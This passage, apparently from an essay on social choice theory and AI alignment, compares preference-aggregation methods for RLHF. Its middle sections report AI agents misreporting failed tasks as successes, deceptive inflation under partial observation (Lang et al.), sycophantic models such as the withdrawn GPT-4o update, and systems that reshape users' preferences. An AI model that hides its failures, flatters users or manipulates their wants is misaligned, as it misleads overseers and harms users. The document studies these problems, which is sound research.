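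If majority preferences form a cycle, as in Condorcet's example, Nash learning chooses each timetable a third of the time. It doesn't maximise any welfare function, although its guarantee is about the sum of utilities. It also can't recover how strongly people prefer one timetable to another if the comparisons don't contain that information. With noiseless choices, A beats both other timetables, so Nash learning chooses A whether or not Cara's ratings are doubled.

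### Near-duplicates and ignored unanimity

In an earlier section, adding two bad timetables, D and E, changed the Borda winner from A to B. Suppose D and E differ only by a one-minute shift. If only D is added, A and B tie. Adding E as well breaks the tie in favour of B, because all three passengers prefer B to D and E, while Cara prefers both D and E to A.

Language models write many paraphrases of the same answer, so this happens easily in RLHF. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and others, which weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to the other answers. If D and E share the weight of one timetable, A and B tie again. The remedy requires people's preferences to change only gradually between similar answers, and somebody has to decide how to measure similarity. It also doesn't remove D's own influence. Exact copies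 don't change the result of Nash learning, but near-copies can.

A reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it computes each score from the answer's features instead of fitting a separate number to each answer. This can cause a different failure. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study rewards that are weighted sums of features. They prove that for Bradley–Terry and a wide class of similar fitting methods, the learned reward can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers.

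In a small version of their construction, each timetable has a score for express running and one for frequency: (2, 1) for A, (1, 1) for B and (0, 0) for C. A variant, C′, scores (−0.01, 0.005), which makes it slightly slower and slightly more frequent than C. Ann and Ben put a weight of 1 on express running and 4 on frequency, so they rank A first, then B, C′ and C. Cara, who lives at a stop that express buses skip, has weights of −1 and 0, so she ranks C′ first, then C, B and A. All three prefer C′ to C. But when the company fits one pair of weights to all their comparisons, it gets about 0.34 for express running and 0.2 for frequency, which ranks C above C′.

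The fit depends mostly on the large differences between A, B and the rest, where a majority favours express running. The difference between C and C′ is so small that ranking them wrongly barely worsens the fit. In the same example, the learned ranking violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires it to match the majority on every pair whenever some reward function can.

The failure does little practical harm in this example, since C and C′ are nearly the same. It matters more because it indicates that the guarantees of the Borda rule don't carry over to the reward models that developers train. Ge and colleagues fix the problem with a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it chooses the answer with the most majority wins among those that a weighted sum of features can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. They present this as a theoretical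 result and don't claim that it outperforms existing systems. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that can be run on real preference data and produces fewer violations of the two conditions than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

Another repair is to learn separate rewards instead of pooling everyone's comparisons. Developers group raters by demographics or by their patterns of choice and learn a reward for each group. They can then show users several answers, pick the one that suits the user, or draw at random from the groups' policies. They can go further and learn a reward for each user, although Halpern and colleagues mention the concern that this may narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

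Each of these policies maximises its own group's reward, but no welfare function ranks the results for everyone. Separate policies work well for a chatbot that can write differently to Ann and to Cara. The bus company has to run a single timetable, so it still needs a rule for combining the groups' rewards.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies maximin to groups. It learns a reward for each group and trains one policy to maximise the lowest expected reward among them. If Ann and Ben form one group and Cara another, the groups' average ratings are 9.5 and 1 under A, 7 and 4 under B, and 5 and 5 under C. The company runs C because its lowest rating is higher than that of A or B.

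This method maximises a welfare function, but that function needs more information than comparisons provide. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards changes none of the predicted choices, so the data don't show which group is worse off, and the designer has to choose the zero point of each group's reward scale.

### Strategic labelling

Raters who know how the system works may also lie. With D and E on the list, B wins, but Ann prefers A. She can claim to rank both bad timetables above C, and C above B. The Borda points for A, B and C then change from 8, 9 and 8 to 8, 6 and 7, and A wins. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any reasonable rule that picks a single winner from rankings will create opportunities to gain by lying.

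A method is strategyproof if nobody can ever do better by misreporting. One approach is to replace averages with medians. The passengers rate B at 8, 6 and 4, and Cara can lower the average by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6. Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to RLHF. Their Median-of-MLEs method, which is approximately strategyproof, estimates each labeller's preferences separately and takes a median of the estimates. A median is less sensitive to exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far away the extreme reports are, but for the same reason it doesn't maximise the sum.

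### Impact space

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) propose working with a system's effects on people's utilities instead of its internal parameters. They assume that each person's utility from an option is a weighted sum of that option's features, and that the system repeatedly chooses between two options.

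Suppose the bus system settles two kinds of question equally often. One is whether to run an express or a stopping bus, and the other is whether to add an evening bus or cut the fare. An express is worth 2 more than a stopping bus to Ann and Ben and 2 less to Cara, while the evening bus is worth 1 more than the fare cut to all three. If the system chooses the express with probability p and the evening bus with probability q, Ann's average gain over a system that tosses a coin is

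½ × 2 × (p − ½) + ½ × 1 × (q − ½).

The system's impact is the pair of numbers ½(p − ½) and ½(q − ½), one for each feature. Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the two, using that person's own weights. Each number can be anywhere between −¼ and ¼, so the possible impacts form a square. With more questions and features, the square becomes a many-sided solid with no dents or holes. Maximising total welfare therefore means finding the corner that lies furthest in one direction, which is a standard and easy problem.

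Everybody wants the evening bus, so q is 1 under every reasonable rule. The rules differ over the express.

| Rule | Express chosen | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | Always | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| Largest sum, nobody below 0 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Follow a random passenger | 67% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Highest minimum | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

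The second rule sets a floor for each person's welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the result always maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare, with extra weight for those the floor protects. In the example, Cara counts twice, so the express and the stopping bus give the same weighted sum, and the 75–25 split maximises it too. A designer who finds it hard to say how much more Cara should count can choose a floor and work out the weight from it. Setting the floor as high as possible gives maximin. Both methods still maximise a welfare function.

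Following a randomly chosen passenger on each question does not maximise total welfare, but it is strategyproof. A passenger's report matters only when the system draws their name, and then they want it to follow their true preference. The system doesn't need to hold a lottery, because a single model can give every passenger the same expected welfare, exactly or to any required accuracy.

In the worst case, this method loses almost all of the attainable welfare. In the kindergarten example, where one child needs a cure and four want another toy, it would choose the toys four times out of five. Majority voting on each question is also strategyproof, but it would choose the toys every time.

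Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF can have the same effect on everyone's expected welfare as following a random rater. This happens if raters choose consistently, each rater answers the same share of every kind of question, the training questions have the same mix as the questions the model receives in use, and the model answers with the fitted probabilities. If developers then push the model hard towards the highest reward, it picks a single winner again, and raters again have an opportunity to lie.

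The researchers applied their rules to data on four kinds of choice: who should receive a kidney, where to send donated food, which of two language-model answers is better, and whom a self-driving car should spare in a trolley problem. They estimated each participant's weights from that person's choices. The language-model data covered 2,387 people and 15 features.

For the language-model answers, maximising the sum, RLHF and the random-rater rule all left some people worse off than a coin toss would. A floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, and a higher floor lowered it more. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people. In the kidney and food data, participants mostly agreed on what they wanted but differed in how strongly they wanted it. In the language-model and trolley data, they also disagreed on what they wanted. The random-rater rule lost only a limited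 part of the attainable welfare in all four datasets, so the kindergarten case seems to be rare in practice.

These findings depend on the 15 features, and the floor doesn't protect Cara on anything she cares about that they leave out. The method also treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences, which has the difficulty described above. In the kidney and trolley data, participants judged what should happen to other people, so a participant is "harmed", or falls below the floor, when the system often goes against their judgement. This is very different from a patient failing to get a kidney.

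### Choosing whose feedback to collect

Human feedback is expensive, so developers increasingly use a language model to predict what people would choose, and ask real people about only some of the comparisons. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a welfare function to decide whom to ask.

Ding and colleagues define each person's utility as 1 minus the average squared error in that person's predicted choices, and combine these utilities into a measure of welfare with a formula from the same family as the power mean. One setting controls how much priority goes to people whom the model predicts badly, and another gives extra weight to a group the designer selects. The method estimates which question would raise welfare most, asks it, updates the estimate and repeats. They prove that choosing one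 question at a time in this way gives the best possible set of questions if the estimates are right.

The researchers tested their method on synthetic preferences for invented people from different regions. In the African data, the labels scored 81.9 out of 100 with no human feedback. Collecting true labels for a fifth of the comparisons raised the score to 85.5 when the researchers chose the comparisons at random and to 90.4 when they used their method. Giving priority to a designated tenth of the people, along with those whose preferences were predicted worst, raised the designated group's score by about 4 points across the four main datasets and lowered the average score by at most 0.2.

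The researchers then trained language models on the labels. With a fifth of the true labels, the models achieved 75 to 86 per cent of the average improvement that came from having all of them. The choice of welfare function, which determines whom to favour, made very little difference at this stage and mattered less than picking informative questions. In the two regions where the researchers compared four settings, each measure of how well the trained model predicted people's preferences varied by at most 0.13 points, while the method's advantage over random questions was at least 0.37.

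The method maximises a welfare function, but its utilities measure how accurately the training data describe people, not how well the system's decisions turn out for them. The bus company could predict all of Cara's choices correctly and still run timetable A.

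## When the system changes what people perceive or want

All the methods so far treat people's ratings as facts for the system to discover. But a system that deals with people can also change their ratings. If the bus company's app wrongly lists an early bus, Cara rates the timetable higher because she believes something false about it. If a year of early starts turns her into a morning person, she rates the same timetable higher because she now wants something different. Cara could correct the false belief by going to the bus stop, but the company can't use facts about the buses to determine whether her new preferences are better than her old ones.

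### Hidden failures

Suppose an office is choosing between two AI agents to book its hotel rooms. One completes 70 per cent of its tasks and reports its failures. The other completes 60 per cent and reports every task as done. Staff who believe the reports see success rates of 70 and 100 per cent, so a system that maximises perceived success picks the worse agent.

Staff will notice some of the hidden failures, for instance when a guest arrives and has no room. If they notice a share d of them, the worse agent's perceived success rate is 100 − 40d per cent, which falls below 70 per cent only when d is above three-quarters. Thoroughly checking a random sample of tasks is more effective. With 50 checked tasks from each agent, the better one would show the higher success rate more than 80 per cent of the time, and with 180 from each, about 97 per cent.

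*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses RLHF when evaluators see only part of what happened. G is the true value of a course of events, and G_obs is the value the evaluator expects, given their beliefs about what they couldn't see. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator compares courses of events by G_obs, with noise as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the same events always look the same to the evaluator, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs up to a constant. The trained policy therefore maximises the average of G_obs instead of the average of G.

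When G_obs is higher than G, the difference is the overestimation error. When it is lower, the difference is the underestimation error. The paper then defines two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference policy:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and also looks better to the evaluator.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but is in fact worse.

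The table adds a sceptical evaluator, who believes only half of all undocumented claims of success, and a third agent, which documents its work so thoroughly that nobody can doubt it. The documentation takes time, so this agent completes only 55 per cent of its tasks.

| Evaluator | Agent | True success (%) | Perceived success (%) | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Reports failures | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
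| Trusting | Hides failures | 60 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Sceptical | Reports failures | 70 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Sceptical | Hides failures | 60 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Sceptical | Documents everything | 55 | 55 | 0 | 0 |

The trusting evaluator's choice shows deceptive inflation, and the sceptical evaluator's choice shows overjustification. General scepticism doesn't lead the evaluator to choose the best agent, because halving every claim of success also discounts the true ones. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. The supervisor learns more about what the student did, but the student makes less progress.

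"When Your AIs Deceive You" (Lang et al., 2024) proves that if RLHF produces a policy that is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look optimal to the evaluator, then the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best one. Perceived success equals true success plus overestimation minus underestimation. The learned policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its overestimation minus its underestimation must be larger. Either the evaluator overestimates it more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which is overjustification. The argument does not require the agent to intend to deceive anyone, and it does not show how large the loss will be.

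Evaluators could avoid this problem if they knew the agent's record. If the staff knew that the second agent hides its failures and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, they would value each of its claims at 0.6 and choose the first agent. Lang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears for an evaluator who knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly, but they consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

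Developers could also try to model what evaluators believe and correct for those beliefs. This sometimes fails even with a perfect model of the evaluator. In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and can suppress the error messages. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. A learner could wrongly infer that people strongly prefer suppressed error messages. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it three times, once by luck.

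The staff wanted hotel rooms, so the second agent did something wrong even though the staff perceived a success rate of 100 per cent. A strict believer in perceived utility might disagree, but it seems better to take people's preferences as given and combine them with the best available information about what happened. This is a modest version of Harsanyi's informed preferences. It is easy to defend when the missing fact is whether a booking exists, but much harder when it relies on the system's prediction of what a career in music would feel like.

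### Flattery

A system can also create false beliefs by agreeing with people too much, which AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

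OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' positive response.

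This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it includes no data separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The decision to release the update is clearer evidence, because OpenAI followed the favourable ratings despite its testers' doubts. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

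*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measures how common sycophancy is. The researchers gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time on average. In an example reported by The Decoder, somebody had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and faulted the park.

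Because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts that people had condemned, any mistake a model made would count as sycophancy. However, the models also approved of users' actions far more often than human advisers did on general requests for advice, where the humans approved 39 per cent of the time. When users described harmful actions, such as faking a supervisor's signature, the models approved in 47 per cent of the answers that took a clear side. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

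They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the US on how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

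| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varying the stated source (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had met with disapproval, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50 per cent of those who had met with approval. A warmer tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted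 the source less, but the reply influenced them just as much.

These are large effects for a single exchange, but the experiments had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took supposedly neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may come from disapproving answers making people feel worse about themselves rather than flattery making them feel better. The live chats also had no independent verdict on who had been in the wrong. Some participants may have had good reason to feel justified, in which case the disapproving model misled them.

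The ratings in the table come only from the person who asked for advice. If the advice leads that person not to apologise to a friend, the ratings don't include the effect on the friend. So a system trained on users' ratings can lower total welfare even if every rating correctly reflects how good the advice was for the user.

Sycophancy may do more harm to people who are already unwell. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tended to last longer when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusions. This correlation may arise because people with stronger delusions talk for longer and draw more endorsements.

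### Rating the advice after seeing the result

If immediate ratings reward false hopes, developers could wait to collect ratings until people know how things turned out. This is slow, and sometimes it would mean letting people suffer the consequences of bad advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating the consequences. In its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a user talks to an assistant and makes a decision, a separate model predicts the outcome, and the evaluator rates the assistant only after seeing that prediction.

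The prediction has to be independent of what the assistant said, but it doesn't have to be very accurate. An evaluator who rates immediately relies on beliefs the assistant has influenced, so the assistant can get a higher rating by exaggerating. If the outcome model isn't given the conversation, exaggerating doesn't improve the predicted outcome.

Liang and colleagues tested this mainly on a shopping assistant. A simulated customer wanted a product with some feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant knew the details of three products. The customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying twice as much as necessary gave a utility of 0.5.

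| Feedback used to train the assistant | Rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by a smaller, less accurate model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Immediate feedback produced an assistant with nearly perfect ratings, but its customers would have been much better off buying nothing. For example, it claimed that products had 8K resolution when they didn't.

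The researchers also tested two assistants on 200 real people, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight. Right after the conversation, their average ratings were about the same, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement, the first assistant's average fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for the first assistant and 0.43 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64 per cent for the first and 23 per cent for the second.

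This is good evidence that immediate ratings can hide a large loss in a setting where somebody can check the outcome. However, the training used a language model in place of human evaluators, and the assistants were small models that were already old in 2025. Training on shopping alone reduced a standard measure of sycophancy from 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate feedback raised it to 0.700. The reduction is small and doesn't show that the method would prevent the kind of flattery that Cheng and colleagues studied.

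Hindsight also has to reach far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues show that if evaluators see N steps of consequences, the remaining future can change the comparison between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With ratings from 0 to 10 and γ = 0.9, this is about 31 points after ten steps and 4 points after thirty, out of a possible 100. Ten steps may be enough for choosing a television but not for advice about a marriage.

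In the study with real people, participants who didn't buy anything learned nothing further, so this kind of feedback would rarely penalise an assistant that talked customers out of a good purchase. Hindsight also doesn't make people's memories reliable. The colonoscopy patients who preferred the longer procedure gave their ratings after going through it.

### Three ways to judge a change of preference

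So far, the system has affected only what people believe. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll et al., 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cases where the system can also affect what people want. The resulting model, called a dynamic reward MDP, includes a set Θ of all the preferences a person might have. Each θ in Θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), which scores moving from state s to state s′ through action a. The system's actions can change the person's θ, which can change the score given to the same step.

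Suppose the company's app offers Cara the same thing to do on her journeys for two years. She likes novels and always will. She is less keen on a puzzle game but would get hooked on it after a year. She would hate a language course at first but love it in the second year.

| Activity | Rating in year 1 | Rating in year 2 | Total by initial preferences | Total by current preferences | Total by final preferences |
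|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 6 | 6 | **12** | 12 | 12 |
| Puzzle game | 5 | 8 | 10 | **13** | 16 |
| Language course | 1 | 9 | 2 | 10 | **18** |

If the app judges by Cara's initial preferences, it scores both years as she would before anything changed, so it offers novels. If it judges by her current preferences, it scores each year as she does at the time, so it offers the game. If it judges by her final preferences, it scores both years as she would at the end, so it offers the course.

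A system that judged by final preferences would choose the language course, which may look like the best choice. If the third activity were instead a channel of conspiracy videos that Cara found repellent at first and gripping later, with the same ratings, the system would choose that too. The rule favours whatever makes people most enthusiastic in the end, so a company that followed it might do best by changing passengers' preferences until they loved long waits.

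Using Cara's initial preferences protects her from this, but it also rules out the language course, even if she would be grateful for it for the rest of her life. Initial preferences may also result from past hardship, as with the villagers who had given up hoping for an evening bus. The company also has to decide which date counts as "initial". If it measures Cara's preferences again each year and uses the latest ones as the starting point, any change it caused last year counts as her own preference this year.

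A system that adds up ratings as they come in judges by current preferences, which seems a natural compromise, but its choice depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the ratings stay at their second-year level from then on. The system picks novels if it looks one year ahead and the game if it looks two to four years ahead. The game and the course tie at five years, and the system picks the course at six or more. The longer the horizon, the more the system gains from changing Cara now to collect high ratings later. A short horizon weakens this incentive but also makes the system ignore slow harms and benefits.

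Adding Cara's 5 in the first year to her 8 in the second also assumes that a point meant the same to her before and after the change. This is Robbins's objection applied to one person at two times. Cara can at least remember being her earlier self, though the cold-water experiment suggests that memory is a poor guide to how much people suffered.

Another option is to let the app change Cara's preferences only if she would prefer the result by both her old standards and her new ones. This rule excludes the conspiracy videos, but it also excludes the puzzle game and the language course, because Cara preferred novels in the first year. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment with a person whose preferences can change, and find that each one either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. They also show that existing alignment methods, which assume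 fixed preferences, may systematically reward questionable influence.

### What recommender systems change

These examples assume that a system can change people's preferences, and the evidence for this is mixed. The clearest effects are on ratings. In laboratory experiments published in 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people a television programme or jokes with a predicted rating, which the researchers had sometimes made too high or too low. People's own ratings moved towards the prediction. The prediction may have changed how much they enjoyed what they saw, or they may just have used it as a starting point for their answer. Either way, a system that learns from such ratings is partly learning from its own predictions.

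Errors can also grow through repeated interaction between people and AI systems. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites a 2025 study by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, which found that such interaction can amplify biases in people's perceptual, emotional and social judgements.

Most of the large field experiments concern politics. In the Facebook and Instagram experiments mentioned earlier, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranking algorithm with a chronological feed around the 2020 US election. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw quite different posts, but their political attitudes didn't change significantly. In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues published experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube. Recommendations designed to draw people towards one side had only limited effects on their opinions, at least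 in the short run.

Other researchers have found effects. In a ten-day experiment on X (formerly Twitter) in 2024 with 1,256 people, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved posts expressing hostility to political opponents up or down in people's feeds. This changed how warmly participants felt about the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

A study of X by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, published in 2026, may explain some of the null results. Over seven weeks in 2023, users who switched from a chronological to an algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative views on some issues, including which policies should have priority. Those who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change. The algorithm had led users to follow new accounts, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Experiments that switch an algorithm off,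 like those on Facebook and Instagram, could therefore miss changes it made years earlier.

All of these studies are short compared with the years people spend on such platforms, and they mostly measure attitudes to parties and policies. They give little support to the idea that a feed can quickly make people want whatever its designer chooses. But even slight changes to each person can matter when a system serves hundreds of millions of people, and training a system on ratings rewards it for changing people in whatever way raises their ratings.

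### When influence is legitimate

Teachers, doctors and friends change people's preferences too. A school may deliberately teach a child to enjoy reading, and a doctor may persuade a smoker to want to quit. If influence were wrong in itself, both would be wrong, so a critic of the conspiracy channel needs a test that distinguishes it from the school.

| Influence | Did the person ask for it? | Do they approve afterwards? | Would it work if they knew how it worked? | Does it give them good reasons? |
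|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language course Cara signed up for | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| School teaching a child to enjoy reading | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Doctor warning a smoker | Not always | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Habit-forming game | Sometimes | Often | Yes | No |
| Conspiracy videos on autoplay | No | Yes | Less well | No |
| Flattering advice | No | Yes | Probably less well | No |

Asking people afterwards whether they approve of the change is the least useful test, because a company could pass it by manipulating them thoroughly enough that they approve. Asking them beforehand is better, but children can't judge an education they haven't had, and adults can't always foresee how an experience will change them.

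The disclosure test is whether an influence would survive if people knew how it worked. This counts against flattery, since a user who knew that an assistant approved of everybody would have little reason to value its approval. The second experiment by Cheng and colleagues showed that telling people that advice comes from an AI is not enough. Participants would have needed to know how readily such models take the user's side. But disclosure fails as a general test because the habit-forming game can keep players hooked even when they know exactly how it does so.

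Requiring good reasons works for the game but is too strict for education, which relies partly on practice and habit. It can also be too lenient. A feed made up entirely of true stories about crimes by immigrants gives readers facts, but the selection misleads them about how common such crimes are.

One could also compare the change with what would have happened without the system. In a 2022 paper on recommender systems, Micah Carroll and colleagues suggested estimating how users' preferences would shift under recommendations considered safe, and penalising a system for moving them far from that path. Somebody still has to decide what counts as safe. A chronological feed also influences people, since it favours accounts that post often, and without a language course Cara may spend the time playing games on her phone.

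None of these tests works alone, but a company can combine them with a rule about incentives, which is easier to apply because it concerns the system's objective rather than Cara's mind. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed in 2022 that designers should remove any reward a system earns through changes in sensitive things such as a user's preferences. The app would plan as if Cara's tastes would stay the same, so the higher ratings she would give after getting hooked on the game wouldn't count in the game's favour. She could still choose the language course for herself.

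This removes the app's incentive to change what Cara wants, but the app could still change it by accident. If she had started out liking the game slightly more than novels, the app would offer it for that reason alone, and she would still get hooked. To detect such changes, the company could give a randomly chosen group of passengers a plain version of the app and compare what the two groups want a year later.

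## Rights, consent and deliberation as limits on maximisation

An app that ignores the higher ratings it could get by changing Cara's tastes gives up some perceived utility on principle. People also want systems to respect promises, privacy and the freedom to run one's own life, regardless of the total ratings. Maximising the product of the ratings or the lowest rating, instead of the sum, doesn't guarantee this, because those rules also depend only on the ratings.

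### Two readers and one book

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) showed that even a very small amount of personal liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle. In Sen's example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy the book, but would enjoy the thought of Prude reading it even more.

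| | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude's rating | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Lewd's rating | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Sum | **16** | 6 | 10 |
| Product | **60** | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest | **6** | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each person may decide whether he himself reads the book. Lewd wants to read it, so "Lewd reads" should rank above "nobody reads". Prude doesn't want to, so "nobody reads" should rank above "Prude reads". But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads" should rank above "Lewd reads", and the three rankings form a circle.

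Sen's theorem shows that this problem is general. No rule for ranking options collectively can accept every possible set of individual preferences, follow every unanimous strict preference, let at least two people each settle the ranking of one pair of options, and still avoid cycles in the resulting ranking. The theorem doesn't assume Arrow's independence condition, so dropping that condition doesn't directly resolve the conflict.

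Welfarist rules avoid the circle by giving up each person's liberty to decide whether to read the book. Any formula that rises when everybody's utility rises ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", and with these numbers all three formulas rank "Prude reads" first. A library system that maximised ratings would therefore give the book to Prude, who doesn't want to read it.

Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. Prude could then promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to, and both would prefer the result. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, defends this solution and argues that preventing the bargain would be paternalistic. The political theorist Russell Hardin similarly argued that the freedom to exchange and make contracts is itself one of the most important liberal rights.

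Sen replied that Lewd can't easily check whether Prude reads the book. He also found it hard to justify a solution that always sacrifices personal rights when they conflict with unanimous preferences. He added that the two might refuse the trade because they believe in minding their own business.

Chang answers that difficulty enforcing the trade doesn't show that it would be bad if it could take place. Someone who refuses the trade has shown that he doesn't prefer it, all things considered, so there is no unanimous preference to violate. Sen resisted this by defining utility as happiness instead of choice. Both people might be happier after the trade, even though neither would make it.

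If the ratings in the table measure expected enjoyment, they stay the same when Prude and Lewd refuse the trade, so a system that maximises the ratings imposes the trade anyway. Gibbard's solution requires the system to ask Prude and Lewd whether they agree to it.

### Malicious and meddlesome preferences

Another solution is to ignore preferences about other people's reading. Prude's and Lewd's preferences about their own reading then lead to "Lewd reads".

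The case for excluding some preferences is much stronger when they are hostile. Suppose 5,000 passengers dislike sharing the bus with the 20 residents of a migrant hostel. If the bus skips the hostel, each resident's rating falls from 6 to 1, and each hostile passenger's rises from 7 to 7.1. The gains total 500 points and the losses 100, so the sum of ratings favours skipping the stop, and the product does too. Maximin protects the residents, but only because they would end up with the lowest ratings. If the hostile passengers were the worst off, maximin would satisfy their hostility first.

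R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, dismissed such cases as fantastic, arguing that real bigots don't gain enough to outweigh what their victims suffer. Chang points out that the gains needn't be intense, since more bigots would also increase the total. Giving hostile preferences a smaller weight only raises the number of bigots needed. If the company counted these preferences at a tenth of their strength, the gains in the example would fall to 50 points and the stop would stay, but a little over 10,000 hostile passengers would be enough to remove it.

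John Harsanyi, whose theorems supply the best arguments for maximising the sum of utilities, excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice from that sum. He thought that utilitarian obligations rest on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt another. In his view, a malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but their malicious preferences don't count.

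Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about one's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences, about what other people should get. A white applicant might favour a segregated law school because it improves his chances of a place, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin would ignore all external preferences, including kind ones, because counting them would make how well a person does depend on how much others like them. He called this a form of double counting. H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring external preferences looks more like undercounting the people who hold them.

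Excluding every preference with a moral or political source would go too far. Chang's example is environmentalists who recycle out of conviction. A planner who ignored their satisfaction would see the recycling as wasted effort and look for ways to reduce it. Chang would count people's moral preferences about their own lives but exclude those about how others should live. He would lift this exclusion when everybody agrees, because then no one has to make a sacrifice for someone else's preference, so he would allow Prude and Lewd's trade.

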